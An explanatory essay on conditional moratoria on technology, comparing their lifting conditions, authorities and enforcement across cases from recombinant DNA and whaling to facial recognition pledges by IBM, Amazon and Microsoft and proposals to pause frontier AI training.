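# Pausing a technology until safeguards exist: from facial recognition to frontier AI

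## What a conditional moratorium is

A conditional moratorium is a temporary stop on a technology, or on one use of it, that is meant to end when stated conditions are met. The word "moratorium" comes from debt law, where it means a suspension of a creditor's right to collect, but it now covers many other kinds of suspension. USLegal's *Moratorium Law and Legal Definition* gives the example of a state that suspends executions until it has resolved its questions about the death penalty.

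Calls for such stops in artificial intelligence (AI) have come in two waves. Around 2020 and 2021, human rights bodies and campaigners wanted governments to pause facial recognition and other high-risk systems. From 2023, researchers and campaigners wanted developers to pause or slow the training of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Lawmakers in Italy and parts of the United States have passed laws pausing facial recognition. The calls about frontier AI have so far led mostly to promises and further proposals.

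In *Germline genome editing*, Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) consider a proposed worldwide pause on changes to human DNA that children would inherit. They define a moratorium as the temporary suspension of an otherwise permitted activity. It lasts either for a fixed term, usually with a clause for extension, or until an event specified in advance. They conclude that a permanent or open-ended moratorium "cannot hold".

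Many calls to pause AI ask for a pause "until adequate safeguards are in place". That phrase names an event, but the pause is open-ended in practice if nobody can tell whether the event has happened, or nobody has the job of saying so. A working moratorium therefore needs a lifting condition, which is what must be true, or what someone must show, before the pause ends. It also needs a lifting authority, the person or body entitled to decide that the condition has been met. Some moratoria also have an expiry date, on which the pause ends automatically whether or not safeguards exist.

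*New governance mechanisms and international human rights law* presents moratoria as a middle way for disputes in which values clash and no agreed standard exists, because each side can accept a pause without conceding the argument. Kaan and colleagues also start from the lack of agreement, but they argue that a halt would delay the work of reaching a consensus and that researchers would move to countries with looser rules.

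### Bans, licences, pledges and laws that expire

A ban has no planned end, and only a new decision can undo it. Eric Lander and colleagues drew this distinction in their 2019 call for a moratorium on inherited gene editing, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society: "By 'global moratorium', we do not mean a permanent ban." They wanted a fixed period with no clinical use at all, after which each nation would voluntarily commit to approving no clinical use until certain conditions were met.

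Everyday usage of "ban" and "moratorium" is looser, so it is safer to look for a lifting condition than to rely on the label. Thorbecke (2021) reported a UN call for a moratorium under the headline *Citing human rights risks, UN calls for ban on certain AI tech*. A 2025 statement called for a "prohibition" on superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, but one "not lifted before" two conditions hold, which makes it a conditional moratorium in the sense used here. Yet the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

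Under a licensing rule, applicants who show that they meet the standard may proceed while others wait, so the activity is never closed to everyone. The rule also has no planned end, which often makes it a natural successor to a moratorium that gives a government time to build the licensing office. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 127 prohibitions in its sample. Some jurisdictions forbid a practice outright, as France, Germany and Singapore do in every case, while others permit it subject to conditions. In the United States, the June 2026 executive order on advanced AI expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026).

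A voluntary pledge can have the same wording as a moratorium, but it binds only the organisation that makes it, and that organisation usually also judges whether it has kept its word. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a voluntary arrangement for overseeing frontier AI but acknowledges that the arrangement "will hold the willing", whereas lasting oversight needs a statute with licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions. The conditions in pledges can also be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a promise in one company's safety policy to halt development unless the company had specified safeguards for the most dangerous level of capability, because specifying a safeguard does not prove that it is sufficient.

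A sunset clause makes a law expire after a fixed period so that Parliament can decide on its merits again, according to UK Parliament's *Sunset clause* entry. Such a law lapses unless someone extends it, as Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) describes in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, so those who want to keep the restriction have to act. If a moratorium instead has a lifting condition and no expiry date, those who want the technology back have to act.

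The "moratorium on AI regulation" that members of the US Congress proposed in 2025 was the opposite of a conditional moratorium, because it would have paused states' AI laws instead of the technology.

### Six questions to ask of any pause

Kaan and colleagues say the drafters of a moratorium have to specify its exact substance, any exceptions, its legal and ethical basis, its term, and how it can have real effect. For AI, the list needs more detail about evidence and who judges it. The answers to six questions largely determine how a pause turns out.

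1. What does it stop? A pause can cover research, training, sale, or a single use in a single place. Even serious proposals leave this open. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has argued for a moratorium until 2050 on research that might create conscious AI, and *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024), which discusses the idea favourably, leaves unsettled its scope, its starting point, and what would justify ending it early or extending it.

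2. What must someone show before it ends? The condition may be a legal-procedural safeguard, meaning a rule or institution that constrains use, such as a statute, a judge's prior approval or an independent regulator. Or it may be a technical safety demonstration: evidence that the system itself behaves acceptably, such as test results or a structured argument for its safety. Anyone can check whether a statute exists. Whether a system is safe is harder to settle. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a general trade-off between accuracy (does the condition track the real risk?) and verifiability (can everyone see that it holds?). A fixed time limit scores high on verifiability and low on accuracy. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness scores high on accuracy but only medium on verifiability.

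3. Who has to show it? Traditionally the person who says an activity is harmful must produce the proof. IISD, in *The Precautionary Principle*, describes how that principle reverses the burden, so that whoever proposes the activity must prove it harmless. Critics reply that this can block useful activity wherever the science is uncertain. Most conditional moratoria take the precautionary side.

4. Who decides? The judge may be a legislature, a regulator, a court, an expert panel or the very body that wants to use the technology. Finke considers a council of experts for frontier AI and sees a difficulty. Governments may weigh unemployment against catastrophe differently from the council, or be more or less cautious overall, and a government that expects to disagree may refuse to sign.

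5. What happens if nobody decides? Either the stop continues or it lapses. Finke recommends a five-year limit on frontier training, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions, they may extend the limit by two years or end it. Drafters of existing law have given the restart little thought. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, mostly concerned with halting systems already in operation, and found binding stop requirements in seven and a complete account of when operation may resume in none.

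6. What enforces the stop? The answer may be a court order, a fine, a withdrawn budget, the loss of a customer, or only embarrassment.

### A town and its cameras

Suppose a town's police have connected street cameras to face recognition software. This is remote biometric identification, which means using people's faces or other bodily features to recognise them at a distance, without their taking part. The software turns each passing face into a string of numbers, compares it with the strings stored for people on a watchlist, and raises an alert when two are similar enough. Unlocking a phone with a face is a different task, because the phone compares one willing user with one stored face.

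After complaints, a town council votes to pause the use of facial recognition cameras "until safeguards exist". Two years later, the town has a rule on how long police may keep images, and the supplier has published a test in which the software wrongly matches one innocent face in a thousand. The council also meant to appoint an independent inspector but never agreed on a budget.

If the resolution lets the police chief decide whether its conditions are met, the cameras will probably come back on, because there is a rule and a test, and an error rate of 0.1 per cent sounds small. A privacy commissioner could look at the same test and keep the cameras off until there is an inspector. If 10,000 people pass the cameras each day, one error in a thousand means about ten false alerts daily. If four people on the watchlist also walk by and the software catches all four, ten of the day's fourteen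 alerts are for the wrong person.

If the resolution named nobody to judge the safeguards, the police would need a vote to restart the cameras. Should no councillor want to raise the subject, the cameras could stay off for a decade, in effect a ban that nobody voted for. With a clause ending the resolution after two years, the cameras would come back on even though nobody had found the safeguards adequate. The police and the supplier could also simply wait for the expiry date. Finke sees the same danger in a fixed limit on frontier AI, because developers who expect it to lapse could spend the period preparing to speed up.

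The burden of proof also matters, because neither side can collect local evidence about the cameras while they are off. Without that evidence, the system stays off if the police must prove it safe, but returns if residents must prove it harmful. A town could avoid this problem by running a supervised trial, but it would then need an exception to the pause and someone to decide how large that exception may grow.

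### Pausing uses and pausing training

Human rights calls for a moratorium focus on who may use AI on whom, and where, and their supporters see the harm as already happening. At the launch of a UN report in 2021, the UN official Peggy Hicks said of AI that "it's not about the risks in future, but the reality today" (UN News, *Urgent action needed over artificial intelligence risks to human rights*, 2021). The calls vary in scope. Michelle Bachelet, then UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, first sought a moratorium on facial recognition at peaceful protests (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *New technologies must serve, not hinder, right to peaceful protest*). In 2021 she widened it to remote biometric recognition in public spaces and to other high-risk AI. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2021) went further and wanted to halt both the development and deployment of all biometric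 technologies. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, a later UN report applied the "until adequate safeguards" formula to hacking tools. Most of the conditions are legal and procedural safeguards, such as data protection law and independent oversight, but some are technical requirements about accuracy and discrimination.

Calls for a pause on safety grounds target the training of new models. To train a frontier model, a developer runs vast amounts of data through it on large clusters of specialised chips and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. A pause on training can still allow people to run finished models, which engineers call inference. The best-known call, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), concerned only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Later proposals often base the limit on computing power. *The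 Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which states would prohibit training above a set amount of computation, track AI chips, and restrict research that undermines the limit, while people went on using existing systems. Finke points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving models beneath such a cap. Some recent proposals are for pacing, which means limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping training altogether.

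Calls for a pause on safety grounds tend to make lifting it depend on technical demonstration, and the conditions can be very demanding. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes lifting a global halt once humanity has "justified confidence that advanced AI development will not cause catastrophe". There is no procedure for establishing that humanity has this confidence, so a government adopting the condition would still have to name who has the authority to lift the halt.

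### Soft and binding law

Soft law consists of international texts that states or UN bodies adopt or issue without creating a legal duty. A High Commissioner's recommendation is soft law, so a government that ignores it may face criticism but breaks no law. Binding law creates duties, through a statute within one country or a treaty between several.

Non-binding instruments (soft law) can still have force if someone with leverage adopts them, which is partly why Kaan and colleagues prefer them for gene editing. Medical journals, for example, can make ethical standards a condition of publication. They also think treaties take so long to negotiate that the science may advance beyond them.

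Binding law can take years to take effect. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Its explanatory report describes each party's duty to assess the need for "moratoria, bans, or other appropriate measures" against uses of AI that the party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The drafters advise review procedures so that a government can lift a moratorium or ban once the risk has fallen. Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union.

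## Earlier moratoria on technologies and how they ended

Researchers and governments paused technologies decades before anyone proposed pausing frontier AI. Of the five pauses described here, two ended when officials issued new rules, one became permanent, one has lasted more than thirty years past its promised review, and one never became established.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In a letter to the journal *Science* in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere not to start two types of experiment, though other recombinant DNA work could continue. The first type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the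 ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a bacterium.

The pause was to last "until attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards" and scientists had at least partly resolved the open questions. This was a modest condition because it did not require a finding of safety. The letter did not specify who could lift the pause, but its signatories proposed an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines. In practice, the meeting and the committee decided whether the condition had been met.

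No law enforced the request. Many scientists protested, yet according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed it. The field was small, and the signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the technique. Anyone who ignored the request would also have had to publish the results in front of colleagues who were holding off on their own experiments.

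About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and others, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. According to their published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the purpose was to review progress and discuss how to deal with the possible biological hazards. Participants agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Those precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets and controlled air flow, and biological, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few of the most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. In June 1976 the NIH turned this scheme into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow.

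Scientists replaced the moratorium on recombinant DNA research with graded rules before anyone had shown that the research was safe. They could do so quickly because those who wanted the work to resume also knew enough to design the precautions. They can be criticized for judging their own case and for leaving biological weapons and wider ethical questions largely off the agenda. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, paused the higher-risk experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board of residents from outside the field. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra safeguards, which the council made law in February 1977.

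### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Forty years later, the US government paused new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. These experiments deliberately make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly, usually to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. The pause followed a series of safety breaches with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories (Steenhuysen, 2017, *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*). Officials asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily, and privately funded laboratories could continue.

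BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) explains that funding could resume once the Department of Health and Human Services had published a framework for reviewing proposals. The government did not require any particular finding about the research's risks and benefits, although an advisory board spent much of the pause on them. The department published the framework on 19 December 2017, and the NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) came out the same day. From then on, a panel would assess the safety, benefits and ethics of any proposal likely to produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen before the department considered it for funding.

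Publishing a framework was easy to verify but did not show that the research was any safer. The NIH, which funded the research, belongs to the department that wrote the framework, so that department both set the terms for lifting the pause and judged that it had met them. The pause initially covered 21 projects, but the NIH granted exceptions to ten. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, said that lifting the pause was no great shift because his agency had continued to assess and fund some of these experiments throughout (quoted in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*). CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that experts were broadly pleased, though some pointed out that nobody had settled how journals should publish the results.

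The settlement lasted less than eight years. The dispute over whether Covid-19 had come from a laboratory revived the subject, and in May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader oversight policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before it did, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed officials to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until they had replaced the 2024 policy. They had 120 days to replace it. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The 120 days ran out in September 2025 without a new policy, and the research stayed on hold because the deadline did not apply to the suspension.

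### Commercial whaling since 1982

The whaling moratorium is binding law, and its drafters tied it to science. In 1972 a UN conference called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. The International Whaling Commission, the treaty body that sets catch limits, had only 14 member governments at the time and declined, preferring to manage each species and stock separately. By 1982 the Commission had more members, and the state of many stocks was still uncertain. The 37 members present that year voted by the required three-quarters majority to set every commercial catch limit at zero.

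*Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* applies the zero catch limit on whales to the 1985/86 season at sea, the 1986 coastal season, "and thereafter". Members were to keep the limit under review "based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990 at the latest, they were to comprehensively assess its effects on whale stocks and consider setting other limits.

The commission promised to assess the moratorium's effects and consider changing the catch limit, but it never specified how many whales would be enough for commercial whaling to resume. If members did nothing, the limit stayed at zero. Changing it required three-quarters of the votes cast, so slightly more than a quarter could keep the moratorium in place for any reason.

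The review date passed quietly. In July 1990, the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1990) moved the season dates in its tables forward by a year. Members were still moving the dates forward in 1998 because they had not modified the zero catch limits at that meeting, according to the Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1998).

The commission's scientists did much of what the members had asked. They devised a method for calculating cautious catch limits from population estimates and past catches, and recommended it unanimously. When the members would not adopt it in 1993, the chairman of the scientific committee resigned. The members accepted the method a year later, but would not use it until they had also agreed on a system of inspection, which they never did. By then many governments opposed commercial whaling regardless of how many whales there were.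 At the 2018 meeting, the members rejected Japan's proposal to resume limited commercial hunting by 41 votes to 27. A majority also declared that it was important to maintain the moratorium, which had begun as a pause for science but which most members now treated as a ban.

The moratorium on commercial whaling was weakly enforced, partly because the whaling convention does not bind a government to a new limit if it objects in time. *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* lists objections by Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983. Japan withdrew in stages in 1987 and 1988, after the United States had threatened its fishing rights in American waters. *The "Whale War" Between Japan and U.S* traces the two countries' long confrontation over whaling. Norway never withdrew and resumed commercial hunting in 1993. Japan kept killing whales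 under the convention's exception for scientific research, then left the commission in 2019 and reopened commercial whaling in its own waters. Even so, the worldwide commercial catch is a small fraction of what it was before 1982, and several populations have grown strongly.

### Driftnets: soft law that worked

Large-scale driftnets hang in the open ocean and entangle whatever swims into them, including dolphins, turtles and seabirds. Some were more than 30 miles (48 kilometres) long, according to the preamble to UN General Assembly resolution 44/225, *Large-scale pelagic driftnet fishing and its impact on the living marine resources* (1989). The Assembly recommended moratoria on the high seas by 30 June 1992. It put the burden of proof on the fishing nations, since a region could avoid or end a moratorium only if the countries concerned took effective conservation measures based on a joint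 "statistically sound analysis".

They tried to meet it. Scientists from several countries met in Sidney, Canada, in June 1991 to review the data, much of it from observers aboard the fishing boats. That October Japan, which had one of the largest driftnet fleets, proposed a draft resolution to the UN General Assembly that would have reaffirmed the 1989 terms and asked for more study. The United States and its allies wanted a definite stop, and Japan gave way in November. On 20 December 1991 the Assembly adopted resolution 46/215 without a vote, according to a note to the UN General Assembly's *Resolution on Large-Scale Pelagic Driftnet Fishing* (1992). It called on members to halve their driftnet fishing by mid-1992 and fully implement a global moratorium by the end of that year. According to the preamble, the evidence had not shown that the damage could be fully prevented. This time the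 Assembly set no terms for lifting the moratorium, which made it effectively a ban.

Neither resolution was binding in itself, as Salem Press' *Great Events from History* notes, but the large Pacific fleets of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan stopped more or less on time. By December 1994, UN members were welcoming "substantial progress" (quoted in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing and its impact on the living marine resources*).

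American trade law was probably the main reason the driftnet fleets complied with the moratorium. Under a 1987 statute, the United States had already pressed the three fleets to accept observers and satellite transmitters by threatening to embargo their fish. In November 1992, weeks before the moratorium took effect, Congress passed the High Seas Driftnet Fisheries Enforcement Act, which closed American ports to driftnet vessels and required the president to ban fish imports from any country that would not stop driftnet fishing. Taiwan is the clearest example. It sold fish to the United States and complied with the moratorium, even though it was not a UN member and had no say in the resolution.

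Sanctions also depend on someone detecting breaches, which driftnets made easier. A net tens of kilometres long takes hours to set and haul, and the ship carries recognisable gear. Patrol aircraft and coastguard vessels could find offenders in the few areas where squid and salmon gather, and they had only a handful of fleets to watch. American fishermen who blamed driftnets for their shrinking catches also had strong reason to keep their government's attention on the issue.

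Compliance was poorer without that pressure. Italian boats kept using long driftnets for swordfish in the Mediterranean until a lawsuit by American conservation groups forced the US government to start the sanctions procedure against Italy in 1996. The UN General Assembly's *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing* (1996) still urged members to comply.

### Lethal autonomous robots, from 2013

The call to pause autonomous weapons was also soft law, but the countries with the most leverage were among those it was meant to restrain. Christof Heyns was an independent expert who reported to the UN Human Rights Council. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) defined lethal autonomous robotics as weapon systems that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

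Heyns argued that little may be known about a weapon's risks before it exists, and that once it exists, the people with a stake in it may be strong enough to prevent its control. He therefore wanted every state to declare a national moratorium on at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of such weapons. The list does not include research, and Heyns acknowledged that the freedom of scientific study weighs heavily against regulating research.

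Heyns wanted the moratoria to last until states had established an "internationally agreed upon framework" on the future of the weapons. He did not make lifting them depend on a technical test, such as showing that a robot distinguishes civilians from soldiers at least as well as a human does. He accepted that robots might sometimes comply with the laws of war, and that they do not kill out of panic or revenge. But he also asked whether it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, and if it is, no test result can make it acceptable. A political agreement could settle both the question of compliance and the moral one. Even then, anyone who wanted to deploy such a weapon would have to justify each specific use with "considerable proof".

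The proposal was weak because lifting the pause required a framework agreed by states, including those developing the weapons. Agreeing would free those states from a moratorium only if they had first imposed one on themselves. Heyns praised a 2012 US Defense Department directive as "a form of moratorium" because it barred such weapons unless certain procedures were followed. However, an approval process run by the department that wants the weapons is closer to a licensing rule.

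Twenty-four states took part when the Human Rights Council discussed his report on 30 May 2013, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) urged all countries to adopt the moratorium. The discussion then moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons and whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Governments began talks there in 2014, and no pause was in force during them.

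In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told an expert group to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature". By September 2026, 76 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of them were parties to the convention, which is a majority of its members, but the convention requires consensus.

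When the parties met in Geneva that November, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that around 100 countries backed binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes how the proposal was weakened overnight. The "protocol" became an "instrument". At about two in the morning, the text still contained the word "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

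The decision of 21 November 2026 has the expert group develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only at the end whether it will be binding (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The Swiss chairman called the decision a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

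More than thirteen years after Heyns's report, his condition for lifting the moratorium remains unmet. In 2013 he wrote that nobody had yet deployed the weapons he wanted to hold back, robots with full lethal autonomy. Activists now say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have been used in some conflicts, though not yet widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

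### The five cases compared

| Case | Lifting condition | Lifting authority | Enforcement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | An attempt to evaluate the hazards | Unnamed; in practice the Asilomar meeting and the NIH | Peer pressure, later grant conditions | Graded safety rules by 1976 |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | A framework for reviewing proposals | The US health department | Withheld federal funding | Lifted in 2017; new suspension ordered in 2025 |
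| Commercial whaling, 1982 | None precise; a scientific review by 1990 | Three-quarters of votes in the whaling commission | Treaty law with a right to object, plus US pressure | Never lifted; some countries hunt outside it |
| Driftnets, 1989 and 1991 | Conservation measures based on sound analysis; dropped in 1991 | The countries concerned in each region; nobody after 1991 | US trade sanctions and patrols at sea | In effect a permanent ban, largely obeyed |
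| Lethal autonomous robots, 2013 | An agreed international framework | States collectively | None | No general pause; rules still under discussion |

These cases are well known partly because they produced conferences, treaties or long disputes. A pause that scientists quietly ignored after a month would have left much less of a record, so the table cannot be used to estimate how often moratoria succeed. It also cannot be used to separate causes that occurred together. Driftnet fishing was easy to see, only a few fleets practised it, and a large importer was willing to punish them. One case is not enough to tell whether two of those three conditions would have sufficed.

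The driftnet resolutions show that a pause can work without being legally binding, although much of their force came from one country's statutes. The whaling moratorium shows that a scientific review may not be enough to end a pause. Scientists produced a method for setting catch limits, but members still had the votes to keep the limit at zero.

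## Companies stop selling facial recognition to police, from 2020

In June 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced within four days that they would stop or pause supplying facial recognition to police, though no law required them to. A Minneapolis police officer had murdered George Floyd, a Black man, on 25 May, and the protests that followed drew attention to police surveillance as well as police violence. Consumer Reports' *Big Tech Backs Away From Supplying Facial Recognition to Police* notes that facial recognition played no part in Floyd's death. But studies had found that the software misidentified darker-skinned people more often, and campaigners feared that police would use it on the protesters.

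### Three announcements in four days

IBM was the first company to withdraw. On 8 June 2020 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress that it no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software, as Meyer (2020) reported in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*. Krishna opposed using any such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. He also called for a national dialogue on "whether and how" domestic police should use it, according to CRN's *Arvind Krishna*. IBM withdrew the product from all customers and gave no date or condition for bringing it back, so its decision was closer to a ban than a moratorium. However, the wording "general purpose" left IBM free to build a system for a particular client.

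In June 2020, Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for one year. Rekognition is a cloud service that analyses images and video, and it can compare a face in one picture with a stored collection of faces. In *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, Amazon exempted organisations that search for trafficking victims and missing children, naming Thorn, the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Marinus Analytics. Thorn and Marinus make tools for police investigators, so some detectives kept indirect access. Amazon hoped the year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules", but the pause was due to expire in June 2021 even if Congress did nothing.

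Microsoft followed on Thursday. Its president, Brad Smith, said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights" (quoted by Consumer Reports). Of the three, this was the only true conditional moratorium, because it had no expiry date and would lift only once a legal safeguard was in place. Congress would have to pass the law, but Microsoft would decide whether the law was sufficiently grounded in human rights. Smith added that Microsoft was not selling the technology to US police departments at the time, so it gave up no existing police contracts.

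*What Comes After Big Tech's Halt in Facial Recognition Sales?*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group in Washington, found all three announcements ambiguous about whether the promises covered federal agencies. Amazon had pitched Rekognition to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and Microsoft had tried to sell its software to the Drug Enforcement Administration.

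POGO also wanted the companies to submit to independent assessments before they resumed sales. IBM and Microsoft already let the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, test their systems, but Amazon had refused. Krishna called for audited tests for bias, according to Smart Cities Dive, but no company promised to withhold its product from police until it had passed such a test.

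| | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | General-purpose facial recognition, for all customers | Police use of Rekognition | Sales to US police departments |
| Stated exceptions | None, but custom systems fell outside the wording | Groups helping trafficking victims and missing children | None |
| Federal agencies | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Lifting condition | None | None; a hope that Congress would act | A national law "grounded in human rights" |
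| Expiry date | None | June 2021, removed in May 2021 | None |

### What became of the pledges

In May 2021, a few weeks before its one-year moratorium was due to end, Amazon extended it "until further notice". Reuters broke the news, and the company gave no reason, according to Common Dreams. Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future objected that Amazon "could flip the switch" and resume sales at any time. The terms of the pause did allow this, because Amazon had removed the expiry date without setting a condition for lifting the moratorium, and it was still the only one who could lift it.

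The May 2026 service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, still include the moratorium, in narrower wording. It applies when "police departments" use Rekognition's face comparison feature "in connection with criminal investigations", and it exempts searches for missing persons. The clause does not mention Congress. The terms also set rules for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses face comparison in a criminal investigation. A trained person must examine the evidence before anyone acts on a match that could affect civil liberties. The agency must tell the public how it uses the system. Except in emergencies, it also needs an independent review, such as a warrant, before it can keep a particular person under sustained surveillance.

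The contract oddly contains both a moratorium for police departments and rules for law enforcement agencies. These provisions are consistent only if some criminal investigators do not work for a "police department", a term these clauses leave undefined. Federal agents are the obvious candidates.

In January 2024, a Justice Department list of AI projects showed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to find items such as weapons in images. Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium covered federal agencies. A spokesperson said it was false to suggest that the company had relaxed the moratorium, and that nothing in the disclosure showed the FBI violating it, since many Rekognition features do not compare faces. The reply left open whether the moratorium covers the FBI.

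Another allegation, that British police had run Rekognition on millions of mugshots, has weaker support. It comes from documents in a legal case, which the trade publication Biometric Update described in *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*. The publication had not verified the documents and found some of their points too broad. AWS denied breaching its moratorium.

Microsoft has mostly tightened its restrictions. In 2022 it began requiring new customers to apply for access to its facial recognition and gave existing customers a year to do the same, as it explained in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. In 2024 it extended the police ban to its Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers use OpenAI's models. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* reports that Microsoft had turned down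 a Californian police department that wanted real-time recognition on body-worn cameras and dashcams.

Microsoft's current Azure product terms forbid any use of its facial recognition services "by or for, a police department in the United States", and customers who break the rule risk immediate suspension. The April 2025 version of its code of conduct for AI services refers to a "state or local police department", which leaves out federal agencies. The code also bars police anywhere in the world from using real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings.

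Neither document mentions a national law, so a customer reading them would see an unconditional ban. A Microsoft page on access to the service dates the ban to the announcement of 11 June 2020 but also omits the condition.

The promise is also limited to facial recognition. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud services to an Israeli military unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls.

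In 2023 IBM won a contract worth about $70 million to build a biometric matching platform for the British Home Office, including face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM told critics that the platform compared suspects with stored fingerprints and photographs, could not take in video and did not serve mass surveillance. The contract is consistent with the words "general purpose" in Krishna's letter, which did not mean that IBM would stop helping police to recognise faces.

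### The law that Congress did not pass

Amazon had some grounds for optimism when it wrote in June 2020 that Congress "appears ready to take on this challenge". At a hearing the year before, members of the House Oversight Committee from both parties had called facial recognition "not ready for primetime", according to Smart Cities Dive, but they had not agreed on a remedy.

POGO listed several competing bills. One would have kept facial recognition out of public housing, another would have required a warrant, and a third would have banned its use with police body cameras. A bill from Democratic Senator Chris Coons and Republican Senator Mike Lee would have required a warrant only for tracking someone continuously for three days or more. POGO called it a "rubber stamp" because police could still have scanned whole crowds without restriction.

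The Justice in Policing Act, a broad police reform bill, came closest to becoming law. It would have stopped police from running facial recognition on body camera footage without a warrant. The House passed the bill in 2020 and 2021. Senate negotiators gave up in September 2021, mainly because they disagreed on issues such as when citizens may sue police officers, so the limit on facial recognition did not become law.

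Facial recognition laws are also difficult to draft. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) warns that the lack of a consistent definition may make it harder to write clear, enforceable laws. One bill in the current Congress covers systems that infer a person's emotions or activities from the face or body, while another covers only systems that identify people and verify who they are. A law aimed at police searches could also restrict face unlock on phones if its definition is too broad.

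Incentives were probably a bigger obstacle. No federal law prevented police from using facial recognition, so departments that wanted it and their suppliers could continue without one. Microsoft needed a new law before it could sell to police, but it had no current police sales to lose while it waited. Under a statutory moratorium, police and their suppliers would have had to do the lobbying instead.

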